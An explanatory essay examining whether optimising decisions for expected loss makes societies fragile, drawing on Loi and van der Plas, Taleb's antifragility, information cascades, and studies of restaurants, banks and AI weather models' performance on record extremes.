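# Does optimising decisions for expected loss make societies fragile?

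## What is the argument against optimising for expected loss everywhere?

Banks, employers, insurers and courts now use statistical models to make many of their decisions about people. A model uses an organisation's records about someone, and the outcomes of earlier cases, to predict, for example, how likely a borrower is to repay or an applicant is to do well in the job. The organisation then chooses the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the loss a decision's errors would cause, averaged over the possible outcomes with each weighted by its probability.

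Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, compiled 47 examples of predictive optimisation from 387 reports, articles and web pages. The lender Upstart predicts repayment or future salary to decide whether to offer a loan and at what rate. HireVue's platform predicts success in a job, which employers use to choose whom to hire or call back. COMPAS, a tool for American courts, predicts re-arrest or failure to appear, which informs bail decisions. Wang and colleagues object to such systems mostly on behalf of the people whose outcomes are predicted, who may face an inaccurate or unfair prediction and have no good way to contest it.

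Michele Loi (University of Zurich) and Lonneke van der Plas (University of Malta) raise a different objection in *A blindspot of AI ethics* (2020). They argue that deciding by prediction may be efficient for each organisation in the short run and still harm society once most organisations do it, because society then loses the variety that helps it recover and benefit from rare events.

### How a predictive decision works

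A bank that makes small loans has files showing which past borrowers repaid. Before the bank can use them to choose a model, someone has to specify how bad each mistake is, using a loss function. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a loss function as one that takes a prediction and the true outcome and returns a number for how bad it is to have predicted the one when the other happened. The simplest version assigns 1 to every wrong prediction and 0 to every right one.

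Ideally the bank would want the model f with the lowest expected loss over everyone who might ever apply:

R(f) = E[ loss(f(X), Y) ]

Here X stands for the data on an applicant, Y for what the applicant goes on to do, and E for the average over all possible applicants. Nobody can calculate this number, because nobody knows the true probabilities. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes the usual way out, which is to put the average over n past cases in its place:

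R_emp(f) = (1/n) × [ loss(f(X₁), Y₁) + … + loss(f(Xₙ), Yₙ) ]

The bank's engineers then search a family of models for the one that minimises this average loss. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation; a plainer name is average-loss training.

Suppose the fitted model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt use a toy bank that earns $300 on a loan that is repaid and loses $700 on a default. Refusing a good borrower means missing out on $300 in profit. To minimise its expected loss, the bank should therefore lend only to applicants whose chance of repaying is above 70%.

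| Predicted chance of repayment | Expected loss from lending | Expected loss from refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 × $700 = $140 | 0.8 × $300 = $240 | Lend |
| 70% | 0.3 × $700 = $210 | 0.7 × $300 = $210 | Break-even |
| 60% | 0.4 × $700 = $280 | 0.6 × $300 = $180 | Refuse |

If the model is right, six in ten of the applicants in the bottom row would have repaid. The bank rejects them all, so it never finds out whether the model is right about them. Choosing what looks best now, as the bank does, is called exploitation. Exploration means trying uncertain options to learn about them. The bank could explore by lending to a few of these applicants and accepting an expected loss of $100 on each as the price of the information.

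There are still good reasons to decide by such rules. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men before the Illinois parole board on 21 yes-or-no factors, and the total scores predicted parole violations at least as well as two prison psychiatrists did. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes that study and a century of similar results. In one meta-analysis Recht cites, covering 136 predictions, mechanical rules did better than human experts by about five percentage points or more in 46% of cases, about as well in 48%, and substantially worse in fewer than 6%.

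Recht thinks that judging predictions by their average score almost guarantees that statistical rules will beat experts. If a share q of the people with identical files turn out to repay, the best prediction for that group depends only on q and on the scoring rule. With squared error, a prediction p earns an average penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The best anyone can do is to state the past rate, provided that the future resembles the past. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the way predictions are scored determines which method is best. An expert may notice something that is missing from the file, as in the psychologist Paul Meehl's standard example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has broken his leg this week. Even then, Meehl's answer was to tally how often experts are right when they claim to have spotted such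 an exception, and to ignore them if the tally is poor.

The proviso about the future matters because, as Recht notes, predictive rules go out of date as populations change, sometimes within a few years. Even a large data set can mislead if it comes from places unlike those where the rule is used. Wang and colleagues cite the Public Safety Assessment, a pre-trial tool built on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the training data, and too many people stayed in jail as a result. A careful organisation can try to correct outdated or ill-fitting rules, but Loi and van der Plas raise an objection that would still apply if it succeeded.

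### Loi and van der Plas's objection

The argument uses vocabulary from the essayist and former options trader Nassim Taleb. Something is fragile if variability in its surroundings harms it, robust if variability has little effect, and antifragile if variability improves it. In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, Taleb and Douady (2012) use a coffee cup as an example of fragility, since it withstands any number of small knocks but breaks at one large one. Their example of antifragility is natural selection, where a more volatile environment weeds out species whose advantage depended on particular conditions.

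Resilience is the capacity of a system to keep working through a shock or to recover afterwards. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, distinguish it from robustness and compare it to a rubber band that returns to its shape. Loi and van der Plas combine the two, describing a robust system as one that tends to return to its initial state. They are interested in systems that come out of a shock better than they went in. By shocks they mean what Taleb calls Black Swans, events of low probability and high impact that past data give little reason to expect.

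They trace their argument to Adam Smith, Edmund Burke and Friedrich Hayek. They read all three as believing that people are limited in knowledge and virtue, and as valuing institutions that produce good results even when most of the people in them are wrong. Their modern example is the restaurant trade, which improves as a whole while many owners fail. Organisations that decide by prediction would back only the likely successes, and society would lose what the unlikely ones might have brought.

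They write that the problem would arise "if most organizations are run following the recommendations" of models that learn from past data, and that it would get worse if some regulators ran on a similar logic. They don't explain why regulators would make it worse, but the most likely reason is that a regulator's decisions bind everyone. A firm that organises itself in an unusual way can survive among competitors who would never have chosen that way, but not if a licensing authority scores it against the average of past firms and refuses it permission to operate.

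Three imagined cases carry most of the persuasive load.

In the first scenario, an unmarried man walks from the station to his office each day by the shortest route on Google Maps. If he had wandered, he would one day have passed a music school, taken up the guitar, and met his future wife at the local guitar shop. In the second, Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, lives in an alternative past where software recommends his daily experiments. It picks the question most likely to yield a paper in a high-impact journal, judging by similarity to past publications. When Fleming returns from his summer holiday, he is eager to see the day's recommendation, so he tells a student to tidy the bench and never looks at the strange thing that has happened to his bacterial cultures. In the third, a manager at the games company Atari interviews the young Steve Jobs and likes him. The aptitude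 software, trained on the personality traits of past high achievers, gives Jobs the lowest score the manager has ever seen. Jobs isn't hired, moves to India and becomes a famous guru.

These stories don't all describe the same problem. The commuter's app made no statistical mistake. It found the shortest route, but he wanted more than a short walk. Fleming's software also did what he asked, which was to improve his CV. Only the Atari case shows a model misjudging somebody *because* he differs from the people in its data. But one rejection wouldn't normally end a career in software. For Jobs to give up on the whole industry, other employers would have to reject him too, presumably using similar software, and the story doesn't mention them.

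The cases also rely on hindsight. We can easily imagine losing penicillin and Apple because we know about them, but nobody can describe a discovery that a scientist discarded on a hunch and a recommendation system would have caught. Loi and van der Plas call their cases hypothetical, and their short position paper, written to put a question on the agenda of AI ethics, has no data or formal model. The cases illustrate the worry, but we would need evidence from actual investors, employers and laboratories to show that it is justified, or how large the losses would be.

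"This is not an argument against AI technology as such," Loi and van der Plas write, and they accept that some approaches to machine learning favour exploration over immediate exploitation. They blame short-sighted market incentives, combined with an ethical debate that they think focuses too much on preventing harm. They say engineers often take a request for more robust AI to mean fewer errors on new test data. They argue for nearly the reverse, that society should tolerate some error by short-term standards, and a less predictable future, in exchange for long-term gains. Their thesis is therefore more modest than its headline, because if incentives are at fault, a model trained toward a longer-sighted objective might do none of the damage they describe.

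### Four steps, four places to fail

They do not set the argument out as a chain of premises, but it can be rebuilt as one:

1. Models that learn from the past miss rare events.
2. Choosing the predicted best option every time removes variety.
3. Variety is what allows a society to recover from shocks and to make discoveries.
4. When most organisations decide this way, a local loss becomes a social one.

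Any of these could be false while the others hold, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Rare events can be missing from the data used to estimate expected loss. Suppose one applicant in ten thousand goes on to build a company that employs half a town. A bank with a thousand old files has about a 90% chance of holding no such case, and its average loss then won't reflect the possibility. *The societal and ethical relevance of computational creativity* (2020) makes the same point about systems that profile people from past data, whose predictions leave out unlikely but disruptive events. Human judges learn from the past too, and Recht observes that the expert and the actuary are both stuck when outcomes are completely unlike past experience. The argument can still hold if people are bad at foreseeing rare events, as long as they are wrong in different ways, so that somebody, for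 bad reasons or none, backs the applicant whom everyone else refuses.

This argument depends on variety, both among the people and projects that get a chance and among the ways of deciding. A single employer who always hires the top scorers reduces the first kind. *The societal and ethical relevance of computational creativity* predicts that supervised systems with a narrow, risk-avoiding objective will make decisions uniform and cut society's "exploration power". But ten banks could each minimise expected loss with their own data and models and still disagree about the same applicant. Their decisions will be uniform only if their models are similar. In a monoculture, many decision-makers use the same model or closely related ones; in a polyculture, each uses a different one. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, and Taleb and Douady's examples of hidden fragility include the famine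 risk of a population that depends on one. Minimising expected loss does not by itself create a monoculture, but shared data, suppliers or objectives might.

Loi and van der Plas rely on two analogies, the restaurant trade and biological evolution, to argue that variety brings recovery and discovery. Both are reasonable starting points, but they also show the downside of variety, since most mutations that have an effect are harmful and most new restaurants close. Whether lending or science works the same way is an empirical question, and so is how much variety would be enough.

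The last step in the argument is about scale. If ten lenders judge an unusual applicant independently, and each has a 30% chance of approving the loan, the applicant has a 97% chance of getting a loan somewhere. If all ten use the same model, they all give the same answer, and the chance drops to 30%. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether "most organizations" do decide this way.

In finance, where the data are fairly good, the condition holds only in part. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed financial firms for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) and found that 75% had adopted classical machine learning and 54% had credit risk modelling at the pilot stage or beyond. But adopting a model doesn't always mean letting it make the decisions. For *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the European Central Bank (ECB) questioned 13 banks, ten of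 which used AI for credit scoring. Most had built their scoring models in-house, which is evidence against a monoculture. The models mainly supported human decisions, though decisions on small retail loans were sometimes automatic. The human role varied, and at some banks it was only to explain the decision to customers who asked.

Regulators' use of AI lags behind that of the firms they supervise. Of the 130 authorities in the Cambridge survey, 48% were only exploring AI or not using it, 33% were running pilots and 18% were scaling up. Even those that use it apply much of it to tasks such as spotting market misconduct, which falls short of basing a regulator's decisions on predictions. The aggravating condition that Loi and van der Plas describe is still mostly a worry about the future.

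### Missed gains and failed recoveries

The argument also conflates the claim that society will miss rare gains, such as penicillin or Apple, with the claim that it will recover worse from rare disasters. Loi and van der Plas say that unplanned diversity plays a key role in recovery after a Black Swan and also leads to unexpected opportunities, then announce that they will concentrate on the gains. By contrast, Jin and Lee, who write about AI safety, define a black swan as a catastrophe.

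In the toy bank example, the bank earns $300 if the future founder of the large company repays her loan, the same as it earns from anyone else who repays. Its loss function doesn't include the jobs she creates. Even if a model could foresee her success, the bank would have no reason to accept a lower chance of repayment from her, because the gain goes to other people. Better data would not help, because society misses out as a result of what the bank chose to count.

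Suppose the bank makes 1,000 loans a year to applicants with an 80% chance of repaying, and expects to earn $100,000. If borrowers default independently, roughly 200 of them default every year and the profit is steady. But suppose that only 10% default in eight years out of ten, and a recession pushes the figure to 60% in the other two. The average default rate is still 20% and the expected profit is still $100,000, but the bank now makes $200,000 in a good year and loses $300,000 in a bad one. A recession is a common shock, an event that hits many at once. If every other bank has lent on the same basis, they all run short of money in the same year, which is called correlated failure, and none is in good shape to lend to businesses trying to reopen.

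Variety could help with both problems, but some remedies work for only one of them. A bank can prepare for the recession by holding more capital, without making any unusual loans, but that doesn't help the founder, who needs somebody willing to take a chance on her. And a lender that backs many odd applicants may find the next great company and still go under in the first bad year. Each conclusion therefore needs its own evidence. All three of the imagined cases concern missed gains. Loi and van der Plas make an assertion about recovery from disaster but give no case to support it.

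## How can a society gain from failures that hurt its members?

Loi and van der Plas draw two analogies, to restaurants and to natural selection, in which a system improves while many of its members fail. Taleb explains both by the shape of a curve.

### Convex and concave responses

Suppose a payoff equals x². If x stays at 10, the payoff is 100. If x alternates between 8 and 12, it still averages 10, but the payoff alternates between 64 and 144 and averages 104. The average rises because the upward swing adds 44 to the payoff, while the downward swing subtracts 36. A curve that bends upward like this is called convex, and variation in x raises its average.

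Suppose a knock of strength x does x² units of damage. Knocks that alternate between 8 and 12 do 104 units of damage on average, while steady knocks of 10 do 100. The cup owner's payoff is −x², which is concave (it bends downward), so variation lowers its average. The general rule is called Jensen's inequality.

Taleb and Douady define fragility by what happens to extreme losses. Take an outcome with probability density f, a central value Ω and a much worse level K. Let s⁻ be the average shortfall below Ω, and let ξ be the part of it that comes from outcomes worse than K:

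ξ(K) = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, taken over all x below K

Fragility at K = ∂ξ / ∂s⁻

Something is fragile if a small increase in variation on the bad side greatly increases extreme losses. A response that is concave on the bad side provably produces fragility. A cup responds this way because the harm from a knock rises faster than its force. If ten small knocks did as much harm as one knock ten times as strong, ordinary use would already have broken every cup.

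Antifragility requires limited losses as well as large possible gains. Taleb and Douady class an exposure with both large gains and large losses as fragile, so a lender that backs unusual applicants and goes bankrupt in the first bad year is not antifragile.

### Selection among varied attempts

Trial and error works when errors do little harm and gains are large. Taleb (2012) concedes in *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* that it is not useful in itself, since errors also cause plane crashes. His example is a cook who adds a spice to hummus, keeps the new version if it tastes better and otherwise throws it away. The cook's gain is the change in quality or zero, whichever is larger. If a spice is equally likely to improve or worsen the dish by 1, the average gain from trying it is 0.5. If it could change the dish by 10 either way, the average gain is 5.

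A whole trade can do the same thing without anyone planning it. Suppose ten restaurants each invent a dish, and the quality of the dishes follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best dish is expected to be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, at about 65. With a standard deviation of 20, it is expected to score about 81. The larger standard deviation doesn't improve the average dish, so diners gain only if they recognise the best one and other kitchens copy it. If reviews have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the top-reviewed dish is on average half as far above the mean as the true best. If the restaurants try similar dishes, so that the scores have a correlation of 0.75 with one another, the best dish's expected lead over the mean is also halved.

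If the results of trials are normally distributed, running more of them helps less than one might expect. The best of a thousand is only about twice as far above the mean as the best of ten. Taleb thinks research is different because one trial in a thousand sometimes supplies half of the total benefit, so he recommends dividing a budget equally among as many small trials as possible. As evidence he cites Gerhard Domagk and others, who found the first antimicrobial drugs after hundreds of trials in the 1920s. But Domagk tested dyes systematically, so his example supports searching widely more than it supports relying on human whim, and software could run such a search if someone asked it to.

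The cook can discard a bad batch almost for free, whereas a business costs real money to try. Suppose a venture costs 1 and has a 5% chance of earning its founder 10. Her expected result is 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so a private forecast rejects it. If success would also give other people 40 through imitation, society's expected gain is 0.05 × 50 − 1 = +1.5. Over 100 such ventures, the expected totals are:

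| | Founders | Everyone else | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100 attempts | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Gains from five successes | +50 | +200 | +250 |
| Total | −50 | +200 | +150 |

A better forecast wouldn't change the founder's decision, because her estimate of a 5% chance is already correct. She will go ahead only if she cares about other people's gains, gets a subsidy or overrates her chances. If she wrongly believes her chance is 12%, she expects to make 0.2 and opens the business.

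The example also depends heavily on imitation being worth 40 to others. If it were worth only 5, society would lose 0.25 per attempt on average, even though the loss would still be capped and the possible gain would still be many times larger. Convexity implies that more spread raises the average payoff, but that average can still be negative.

### Restaurants and banks

In *Antifragile* (2012), Taleb argues that local restaurants are antifragile as a group because each one is fragile. They compete, the bad ones close, and the whole trade would be weak if none could ever close. In a passage that Loi and van der Plas quote, Taleb therefore welcomes some overconfidence among owners, provided their failures don't affect others.

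Restaurants close less quickly than people think. In *Only the Bad Die Young*, Luo and Stark (2014) used official records of 81,000 independent full-service restaurants in eight western American states from 1992 to 2011. They found that only 17% failed in their first year, not the nine in ten claimed by a 2003 television advertisement. The rate for other new service businesses was 19%. The median restaurant lasted about 4.5 years, slightly longer than the median of 4.25 years for those other businesses.

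Restaurants fail often, but at about the same rate as other service firms. Compared with other businesses of the same size, restaurants that opened with 20 or fewer employees had a median life about three months shorter, and larger ones about nine months longer. The failure rate is also a poor guide to whether a trade is improving. The median new cleaning company lasted three years, and more than half of new dental practices were still open after 19, but this is little reason to think that cleaning advances faster than dentistry. To support Taleb's argument, we would need to know what surviving firms gain from the ones that close.

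Knott and Posen (2005), in *Is failure good?*, tried to measure this gain in American commercial banking. According to The University Record's *Business failures good for the economy*, they studied the years 1984 to 1997, when nearly 800 new banks entered the market and then failed. Each failure lowered the surviving banks' combined costs by more than $7 million a year. New entrants squeezed margins, which pushed established banks to become more efficient. Survivors could also use what the failed banks had learned or hire the staff they had trained. Posen notes that such benefits also arise when the entrants survive, so the failure itself may add little.

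The study is the best evidence here that a failed firm can benefit the rest of its industry. Unlike in the venture example, however, the failed entrants had not sacrificed anything as a group, since they made average profits of more than $15 million each. The result also fits poorly with Taleb's choice of examples. Murphy writes in *The unconstrained vision of Nassim Taleb* that the book contrasts restaurants, which have little to lose, with "too big to fail" Wall Street. Knott and Posen found that bank failures can benefit an industry too, presumably because these banks failed a few at a time and others could take over their customers. Whether failures spread seems to matter more than the industry in which they happen.

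### Overconfident people and information cascades

An overconfident founder can help others even if nobody copies her product, because her choice reveals what she knows. *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) uses this to explain why overconfidence persists. Its model builds on the information cascade, in which people have good reason to copy those before them and so stop adding their own information.

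*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with Ann, Bob and Carol, who decide in turn. Suppose they are investors considering a new technology that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each does some research, which gives the right answer 70% of the time, and sees what earlier investors did but not what they found.

Ann follows her research and invests. Bob can infer that Ann's findings were favourable. If his are too, he invests; if not, the two findings cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he invests. Carol knows that Ann's findings were favourable and that Bob's probably were. Together these outweigh her own findings, so she invests whatever they are. The next investor therefore learns nothing from her decision and faces the same choice she did, so he invests too, as does everyone after him.

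If each person's research is right with probability p, the chance that the crowd settles on the right answer is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

For p = 0.7 this is about 75%, so a thousand investors do barely better than one working alone. If they could read each other's research, they would almost certainly get it right.

Suppose Bob is overconfident and always follows his own research. He is no worse off for this when his finding and Ann's cancel out, and Carol can tell exactly what both of them found. The chance that the crowd ends up right rises to about 81%. But overconfidence hurts someone who defies a cascade that has already begun. In the original version, if Ann and Bob have both invested and Carol's research is unfavourable, investing is right 57% of the time and refusing only 43%. Bernardo and Welch's entrepreneurs make more mistakes of this kind and die more often, while their groups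 learn from them. The best proportion of entrepreneurs balances the harm to them against the benefit to their groups.

That proportion may be tiny. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar model in which a few people ignore the crowd completely, and proves that the best number of such people grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. If private information is right two-thirds of the time, the paper's formula gives roughly 150 independent deciders among the first thousand people and 400 among the first million. This weakens the case against widespread prediction, because a society could keep learning while nearly everyone followed the crowd. But everyone in the model answers the same question, and its answer never changes. Where the answer does change, old information becomes outdated and society needs a continuing supply of new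 evidence.

Predictive models may not cause cascades. Cascades form because people see others' choices but not the information behind them. A lender's files show who repaid, so lenders that pool their files share information, much as investors do when they share research. But models could cause cascades when their data record other people's decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments in which employers treated a spell of unemployment as a sign that other employers had rejected the applicant. A hiring model trained on such employers' decisions could learn to do the same.

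### Hayek's local knowledge and Sowell's visions

The entrepreneurs in these models know something that others don't. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much of the knowledge an economy uses is of this kind. It is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers have empty space or an estate agent's knowledge of a passing opportunity. No central authority can collect it as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. Hayek concluded that society should leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn what he needs to know about everyone else from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise without needing to know why.

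Hayek argued against a single plan for the whole economy, and he described competition as decentralised planning by many separate people. Fifty banks with fifty credit models would still fit that description, even though each model lumps together applicants with identical files. Some of his examples are also out of date, because a shipping company's software can now list its half-empty vessels.

Hayek and Taleb also value independent decisions for different reasons. Hayek's shipper makes money because he knows about a particular ship, whereas Taleb's restaurateur knows very little and opens a restaurant anyway. We could accept Hayek's case for leaving decisions to well-informed people and still see no reason to encourage badly informed ones.

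Loi and van der Plas connect the two through the economist Thomas Sowell, whose *A Conflict of Visions* contrasts two views of who should make social decisions. On the "unconstrained" view, the people with the most knowledge should make them. On the "constrained" view, no individual knows enough, and society does better to rely on "systemic processes that mobilize and coordinate knowledge scattered among the many". People who hold the constrained view expect "trade-offs rather than solutions".

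Loi and van der Plas place Taleb's concern within the constrained tradition and cite Murphy's article in support. But Murphy argues that Taleb only appears to belong there, because his supreme confidence in his own ability to tell which traditions are worth keeping makes him a kind of social engineer.

The tradition doesn't clearly count against predictive models either. Loi and van der Plas say its thinkers value customs because they hold the experience of many people, filtered by history. A model fitted to a million repayment records could share some of that merit. But ten years of bank data contain fewer kinds of shock than an old custom has survived.

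### Failures that teach nothing

Variety is wasteful if nobody can tell which attempts worked. Markets reveal this imperfectly, since some firms go out of business despite having created useful technology (Hoetker and Agarwal, 2007). Anne Miner's research, as summarised by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggests that an industry can learn from its failures, but that firms disguise them, blame the wrong practices and copy popular ones that don't work. The magazine strategy+business reports a study in which even modest failures in exploratory work cost each firm about $192 million a year in expected cash inflows, money that was wasted when the firm learned nothing it could use.

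Taleb accepts most of this. He writes that nature discards bad mutations automatically, but people have to choose the better result and often choose badly, so he wants researchers to catalogue negative results and funders to pay for them. This narrows the claim considerably, because it means a society gains only from failures that do little harm, are varied and are visible to others.

The failures also have to stay separate. If ten restaurants close for different reasons, the rest of the trade survives and can learn from them, but a common shock that closes every restaurant leaves nobody to learn. In *Antifragile*, Taleb objects to government bailouts because they disrupt a system in which individual firms have to fail for the whole to improve. A bailout also spreads the damage to taxpayers, who cover losses that would otherwise have fallen on the firm's owners and creditors.

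### Who bears the cost

In the venture example, 95 of 100 founders lose their money while other people gain 200. Taleb writes in *Antifragile*, "I detest the notion of improvement thanks to harm to others," and he proposes a National Entrepreneur Day on which the nation would thank those who fail.

Thanking failed founders would not cover their debts, but the public in this example could use part of its 200 to subsidise ventures. A subsidy of 0.6 per venture would cost the public 60 and raise a founder's expected result from −0.5 to +0.1. She could then go ahead with an accurate view of her chances, so society would not have to rely on her overestimating them. Most founders would still lose 0.4, so the subsidy would share the burden with the public without removing it.

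Overconfidence may be beneficial in practice too. *Overconfident entrepreneurs* reports preliminary results in which overconfident founders add economic value on balance by investing more in innovation, though they are also more likely to borrow from informal lenders at much higher cost. This is consistent with Bernardo and Welch's trade-off.

### Can anyone measure antifragility in advance?

Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks whether financial options, evolution and exercise have anything in common, or whether each is antifragile for its own reasons. If "antifragile" only means that something turned out well after a shock, the term can't guide a decision beforehand.

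Taleb replies in the book's prologue that it is far easier to see whether something is fragile than to predict the event that will break it. His test is to ask whether random events would bring the thing more gain than harm. Taleb and Douady offer a numerical version, which varies the stress and checks whether the average result gets worse. They compare it to measuring a child with an inaccurate ruler, which can't give the child's height but can still show that the child is growing.

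We can try the test on the toy bank from the previous section, which makes 1,000 loans and earns $100,000 when 20% of borrowers default. At default rates of 10% and 30% it earns $200,000 and nothing, which still averages $100,000, so the bank looks robust. But if any loss forces it to sell assets in a hurry, at a further cost of $200,000, then it earns $250,000 at a default rate of 5% and loses $250,000 at 35%, and the average falls to zero. We can detect this fragility without estimating the probability of a recession, but only because we tried a default rate high enough to cause a loss and knew what a forced sale would cost.

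Antifragility is harder to establish, since Taleb and Douady say that it takes at least two figures, one for the gains and one for the limit on losses. Critics have compared Taleb's advice on research to buying lottery tickets. He answers that lotteries are overpriced and have a known top prize, whereas the gains from research have no known upper bound. That distinction is fair, but a funder can't work out from an unknown upper bound how much to pay for each attempt. To apply the test to a country's lenders or laboratories, someone would have to specify which variation matters, what counts as a gain and who receives it, all of which Loi and van der Plas leave open.

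## Do models trained to minimise average error fail at rare events?

Loi and van der Plas begin by claiming that models that learn from the past miss rare events. Weather forecasting is a good test of this because forecasters predict temperature and wind worldwide every day and soon find out how wrong they were. They can also compare two kinds of model. Physics-based models calculate the coming weather from the equations of atmospheric motion. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another, usually by minimising an average error.

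### How one bad day counts in an average

Suppose two models forecast the level of a river. Model A is wrong by 1 on ordinary days and by 20 on one day in a thousand. Model B is wrong by 1.3 every day. Their mean squared errors are:

A: 0.999 × 1² + 0.001 × 20² ≈ 1.40

B: 1.3² = 1.69

Training on squared error therefore favours A. The one bad day in 1,000 contributes 29% of A's total squared error, but A's small advantage on the other 999 days outweighs its disadvantage on that day.

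Whether A is the wrong choice depends on how much harm the errors do. If an error of 20 does 400 times as much harm as an error of 1, A is the better model. But if an error of 20 means an unexpected flood that causes a loss of 2,000, A's expected loss is about 3.0, and a town that minimised expected loss would choose B. Squared error leads to the wrong choice in this case because it understates the harm of the flood, which true expected loss counts in full.

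Putting the right price on the flood doesn't help if the town has never recorded one. With 1,000 days of data, the town might see any of the following:

| Bad days on record | Chance | A's average loss if a bad day costs 400 | A's average loss if it costs 2,000 | B's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.69 |
| One | 37% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.69 |
| Two | 18% | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.69 |
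| Three or more | 8% | 2.2 or more | 7.0 or more | 1.69 |

In the top row, the town chooses A however large a loss it assigns to a flood. The problem is worse for rarer disasters. A dam failure with a daily chance of one in 100,000 and a loss of a million would add 10 to the expected loss, several times everything else in the example, but the record would almost certainly not include one.

Loi and van der Plas's claim is therefore a good objection to average-loss training, but not to expected loss as a standard for decisions. Training objectives that give extreme cases more weight can change what a model learns from recorded floods, but they can't help if there are none in the record. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) notes that a forecast built only from past frequencies gives any value beyond the historical record a probability of zero. To do better, a forecaster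 needs to know or assume something about how the world behaves outside the record.

### Why squared error flattens extremes

Minimising squared error can also hide extremes when the data contain plenty of them. Suppose Friday's temperature has an 80% chance of being 34°C and a 20% chance of being 44°C. The single-number forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 36°C. Its expected squared error is 16, compared with 20 for a forecast of 34°C and 80 for 44°C. So the model forecasts 36°C, which won't happen. If the local record is 40°C, the forecast also hides a one-in-five chance of breaking it.

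Suppose the city can spend 1 on opening cooling centres and avoid a loss of 10 if the temperature breaks the record. Keeping them closed has an expected loss of 2, so the city should open them. Officials who see only "36°C" will probably keep them closed. Minimising the forecast's average error has raised the expected loss of the decision that depends on it. A forecast that gave both temperatures with their probabilities would have avoided this problem.

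Even a perfect forecast of the mean will also look bad to anyone who checks it only on days that turned out to be extreme. Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate their scoring method with a normally distributed forecast, with a mean of 41°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, at a place where the record is 40°C. If this forecast is exactly right, outcomes above 40°C average 41.3°C, so the mean forecast is 0.3°C too low for them on average. It is 1.5°C too low for outcomes above 42°C and 2.4°C too low for those above 43°C.

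### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They took the highest and lowest values from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month and each small patch of land, using ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. In the 2020 data, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one patch at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many records.

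They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over the whole year, the AI models mostly had smaller errors, although Pangu-Weather did not beat HRES on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their severity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, while those of HRES grew much less. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling" at the extremes of the past.

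Zhang and colleagues also report that the AI models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. If the models do err together, using several of them would give less protection than it seems to. But the evidence for this is that the models' predictions of records are correlated, and two accurate models would also agree. We would need to compare the models' misses to know how much of the agreement is shared error.

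The growing errors are weaker evidence of a ceiling than they look, because all three AI models issue a single number close to the mean, and a perfect forecast of the mean would show the same pattern. HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather, so it can overshoot or undershoot an extreme without being drawn towards the average. Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting days by their outcome can distort a comparison, so they also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases that both had forecast as records. HRES still performed better.

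Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and found that the result for temperature depends on the dataset used to measure error. On ERA5's heat records, two days ahead, GraphCast's typical error was 1.4°C and HRES's was 2.3°C when measured against ERA5. Against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather, GraphCast's error was still 1.4°C but HRES's fell to 0.9°C. On observed wind records, HRES had the smaller error with either dataset, so its advantage there is better established.

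### Models that forecast probabilities

Newer AI weather models produce dozens of possible forecasts, from which users can estimate the probability of a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with 50 runs of ECMWF's physics model, each from slightly different starting conditions. It covers forecasts of record heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every physics run, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its record, all 50 physics runs were too cool even 12 hours beforehand.

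WeatherNext 2 and GraphCast both learn by minimising an average loss on past data, so averaging alone can't explain why GraphCast flattens extremes much more than WeatherNext 2 does. GraphCast's loss function rewards predicting the mean outcome. WeatherNext 2's loss function compares a range of predicted outcomes with what happened, and on average it is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

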